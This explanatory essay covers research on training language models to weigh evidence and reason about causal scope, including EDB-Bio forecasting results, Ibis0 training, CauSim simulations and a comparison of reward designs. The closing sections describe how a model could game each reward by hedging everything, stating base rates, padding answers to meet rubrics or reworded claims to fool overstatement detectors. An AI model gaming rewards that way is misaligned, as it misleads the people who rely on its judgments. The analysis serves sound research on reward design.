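Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. Igoe and colleagues also rescaled each model's probabilities with a simple formula fitted to other episodes in the same domain. This improved Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.206. Both models could therefore partly tell which hypotheses the evidence favored, but they misjudged how many were true.

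### Which results moved the models

To see how much each piece of evidence counted, Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and asked for a new probability after each. They measured each change by its *weight of evidence*, the change in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

w = 10 log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The unit for weight of evidence is the deciban. A model that moves from 50% to 80% confidence in a claim raises the odds from 1 to 4, a weight of about 6 decibans. Moving from 20% to 50% also multiplies the odds by 4, so it has the same weight. Researchers can therefore use decibans to compare models that started with different beliefs.

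On average, every model raised its confidence too much after supporting results and lowered it too much after opposing ones. Qwen3, an untrained open model answering without reasoning first, overreacted the most. When it multiplied the odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. Some of the apparent overreaction is noise, because these models give slightly different probabilities each time they are asked, and these random changes count as updates.

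How the models treated indirect evidence depended on the domain:

| Question | Too little weight | Too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a drug on a gene | Drugs with the same mechanism (all models) | The summary of the drug's overall effect (all untrained models, especially Opus 5) |
| Link between a variant and a trait | Other variants in the same gene, linked to the same trait | The same variant, linked to other traits |
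| Whether cells need a gene | Models largely followed the experts | Models largely followed the experts |

"Too little" and "too much" here are relative to the experts' ranking, which could be wrong. In the belumosudil episode, the prompt labels artesunate as having the same mechanism as belumosudil because both drugs are inhibitors. But belumosudil inhibits the enzymes ROCK1 and ROCK2, while the data list artesunate as an inhibitor of a different signaling pathway. A model that gives the artesunate result little weight is probably right. Igoe and colleagues accept that some disagreements may reflect flaws in the ranking. A better standard would be how well each kind of result predicts the withheld test, and EDB-Bio's own data could be used to measure this.

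### What training changed

Igoe and colleagues then trained three versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and named them Ibis0. They trained two by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is the outcome, 1 or 0. One of the two writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other answers immediately. The third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text. They trained it with cross-entropy, another strictly proper scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

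Earlier projects used proper scoring rules to train models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct, mostly on factual and mathematical questions. In EDB-Bio, the probability is about an experiment, so a model has to assess the evidence instead of its own reliability.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
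| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

All three trained versions beat the constant forecast in every domain. But much of their advantage over the larger models comes from having learned that about half of the hypotheses are true. After rescaling, Opus 5 did slightly better than the reasoning version of Ibis0. The classifier is the exception, because it also ranked hypotheses considerably better than any other model.

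Ranking can improve without better use of the evidence. On genetic associations, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any results, and seeing 16 results added only 5 percentage points. It must have relied mainly on what it had learned about variants and traits during training. More than half of the genetic test answers had appeared as evidence in its training data, but removing those episodes hardly changed the scores. A more likely explanation is that people tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so a variant in the training data can reveal the answer for its neighbor. On the questions about which genes cells need, the classifier started near 50% and seeing results added 18 percentage points, which is stronger evidence that it learned to weigh them.

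For the drug questions, Igoe and colleagues also trained a simple statistical program on the numbers alone, without the names of drugs, genes or cells. It scored 0.221, compared with 0.206 for the classifier and 0.25 for a constant forecast (lower is better). Even without those names, the program achieved about two thirds of the classifier's improvement over the constant forecast.

Part of the reason may be that EDB-Bio counts a drug hypothesis as true only if the change is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold. About two thirds of the false drug hypotheses are false because the test found no clear change, rather than the opposite effect. A model can thus earn reward by predicting which experiments will give clear results, which is a different skill from judging whether an effect carries over.

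The classifier's beliefs were also the least consistent of the three trained versions. A result moved its belief more when it came first than when it came later. When the classifier saw a supporting result together with an artificial mirror image of that result, its update differed from the sum of the two separate updates by about 4 decibans. The discrepancy was about 1 deciban for the two other versions of Ibis0 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Ibis0 without reasoning came closest to updating by the right amount and to following the experts' ranking. A developer who picked the model with the best Brier score would have missed these differences.

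### Choosing the next experiment

Reasoning well about scope includes knowing which further data would help. Igoe and colleagues tested this by hiding the results of 16 experiments and asking which one to reveal first. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is greatest when the probability of yes is 50%, where it equals 1 bit. If an experiment would move that probability to either 80% or 20%, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.72 bits, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. An irrelevant experiment would leave the probability at 50%, so its expected gain is zero.

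When Igoe and colleagues asked models to choose an experiment, the first one gained at most 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. In their second method, a separately trained model simulated the possible results of each experiment, the Ibis0 classifier estimated how each result would change its belief, and a program picked the experiment with the largest expected gain. This raised the average gain about 2.5 times, to 0.155 bits.

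That comparison is biased toward the elaborate method, because the method chose experiments that would change the classifier's output, and the score measured how much that output changed. Measured by how quickly the probability given to the correct answer rose, the method was only slightly better than asking Opus 5. When asked directly, the version of Ibis0 that answers without reasoning chose experiments no better than the other models did, so training it to give good probabilities didn't by itself teach it which data to collect.

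### Leaving one domain out

If training on EDB-Bio taught a general skill, a model trained on drugs and genes should also do better on a kind of evidence left out of that training. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Domain left out | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
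|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other domains helped every time, but the classifier beat a constant forecast of 50% in only one domain. Igoe and colleagues split the score into two parts to see what had carried over. On the first part, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, the classifier kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement it got from training on all three domains. It kept essentially none of the improvement (between −7% and 10%) on the second part, which measures how well the forecasts separate true hypotheses from false ones.

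Even the first result may mean little. In each of the three domains, half of the hypotheses are true, so a model that had learned only to move its probabilities toward 50% would show the same pattern. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain why calibration transferred. A stricter test would hold out a domain in which, for example, only 10% of hypotheses are true. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 there, while always answering 10% would score 0.09.

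Ranking hypotheses in a new domain requires knowing which differences matter there. Training on cancer drugs doesn't teach a model whether two variants in one gene tend to affect the same trait. Cartwright and Khosrowi identified the same limit for people. General training in scope could teach a model how far to update its beliefs and when to report that it can't tell, but probably not what belongs in the causal diagram.

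A single experiment with three domains can't establish this firmly. Training on thirty domains might reveal patterns that training on two does not. The classifier also had no chance to reason through an unfamiliar kind of evidence, and Igoe and colleagues didn't report the same test for the versions that produce text. Larger models may already have the knowledge that the classifier lacked. Without special training, Opus 5 ranked genetic hypotheses with an AUROC of 0.765. General training might only need to teach such a model to use what it knows.

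### Training on simulated causal systems

Simulations can supply any number of correct answers, including answers about what would have happened to a particular person, which no experiment can observe. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program with one variable set to a new value gives the answer to a question about an intervention.

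Most of the training systems used meaningless four-letter names, so that a model couldn't answer from general knowledge. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, wrote solutions to the questions. A program checked them, and the researchers trained the model further on the correct ones. They started with systems of two variables and worked up to eight. To make lucky guesses rarer, they required the model to give the value of every variable, not only the one the question was about.

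Astorga and colleagues then tested how far the gains carried. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New systems with meaningless names, as code | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Medical systems, as code | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical systems, described in words | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| School math problems in words, with some facts unknown | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| Three standard probability networks, as code (average) | 3.8% | 10.8% |

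The gains carried over to new content and new wording, and to a smaller extent to problems from outside sources. Code was the better starting point even for questions in words. On the medical systems in words, a model trained only on verbal descriptions of the meaningless systems got 19.4%, while the model trained on code got 30.9%. Training on code and then on words gave 34.4%. GPT-5.5 without special training got 44.7% on the meaningless systems and 60.9% on the medical ones in code, so the small model nearly matched it on the kind of problem it had practiced but scored far lower on the other.

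The variety of the simulated systems seems to matter. Astorga and colleagues also trained the model on systems from two simple generators, one that combined variables using only "or" and another that used only "exclusive or". On outside counterfactual questions, these models averaged 11% and 12% respectively, compared with 11% for the untrained model and 18% for the model trained on systems written by a language model. A developer who generated thousands of scope questions from one template could expect a similarly small benefit.

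Each question in these tasks concerns one system, not two differing populations, and gives the model all or most of that system's rules. The model has to work out what follows from changing a variable, but not whether a rule that holds in one place also holds in another. This resembles calculating an effect from a finished causal diagram, which is useful for reasoning about scope but is only the last step.

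When the facts allow more than one answer, CauSim's scoring also works against a model that reasons about scope. Suppose a drug shrinks a tumor only in patients who have a certain enzyme. A patient didn't take the drug, the tumor grew, and nobody tested for the enzyme. These facts don't settle whether the drug would have shrunk the tumor. The scoring rule counts any answer compatible with the facts as correct, so a model gets full credit for saying that the patient had the enzyme and the tumor would have shrunk, or for saying the opposite. It gets no credit for explaining that both are possible. Over many questions, this would teach a model to answer confidently when the evidence leaves several answers open.

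Both problems are fixable. The software already runs each system with one variable changed, so it could also copy a system, change one rule, hide the copy's outcomes and test whether a model can tell if the original result still holds. It already lists the possible answers to each question about what would have happened, so it could reward a model for reporting the whole list. Astorga and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove a model has learned the underlying mechanisms, since the model may instead have picked up patterns in how the questions are written.

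### What each kind of reward would teach

EDB-Bio and CauSim represent two of the main options for a training reward. The others are to score answers against a list of points that experts want to see, and to check them with automatic detectors of overstatement. A model can earn any of these rewards without reasoning about scope.

| Reward | What it can supply | What a model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
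| Measured outcomes | The true answer, including causes nobody thought of | To state the average success rate, or to predict which experiments give clear results |
| Simulated truth | Unlimited exact answers, including "not settled" | To recognize how the simulator builds its questions |
| Expert rubrics | Judgments about real studies that nobody has repeated | To list every possible difference between populations |
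| Overstatement detectors | A quick check on any written claim | To hedge everything |

A proper scoring rule doesn't fully prevent hedging. It rewards a model for being confident only if the model can tell true hypotheses from false ones. A model that can't will score best by giving the average success rate every time, and the classifier may have been drifting toward this in domains it hadn't seen. Developers who use such a reward therefore need to track how well the model ranks hypotheses separately from how well it is calibrated.

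Measured outcomes are also scarce for medical treatments. Large trials in several countries could provide some, with one country's results withheld. The dulaglutide trial is too small for this, because its 154 youths were spread over nine countries, or about 17 per country. Researchers also tend to run a second trial when they doubt that the first one applies. Nobody will test dulaglutide specifically in boys at the 84th percentile of body mass, because everyone expects it to work. A model trained only on extensions that someone thought worth testing would get too many examples of failure and might become too skeptical about ordinary extensions.

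Simulating the truth makes it easy to include the obvious cases, and matched pairs would penalize a model that gives the same answer every time. But the model could still learn to spot the decisive sentence in an artificial description without learning to find the decisive fact in a real trial report, where there is no guarantee that similar people respond alike.

Expert rubrics can cover real reports. But if a rubric gives points for mentioning age, dose and setting, a model can earn them by mentioning all three in every answer. A warning about kidney function would earn full marks on spironolactone even if the model gives the same warning about skin creams. To prevent this, the rubric has to deduct points for citing differences that don't change the effect, so the experts have to agree on which differences those are. The experts can also share a mistake. For instance, training a model to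 follow the EDB-Bio ranking would have taught it to accept the label on artesunate. ToxReason rewarded explanations for matching reference pathways, so it has the same weakness if a pathway is wrong.

A detector alone makes a poor reward, because a score like the one James and colleagues developed doesn't penalize weak claims. "The drug may have some effect in some patients" would get a nearly perfect score for almost any successful trial. James and colleagues found that overstatement often comes from missing detail as well as wording, but a model can improve its score most easily by changing the wording. It could replace "prove" with "suggest" and still leave out the dose and the population.

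A detector could be more useful as half of a reward that also penalizes conclusions narrower than the evidence allows. Applying that penalty requires cases in which the broad claim is known to be correct, which could come from measured outcomes or simulations.
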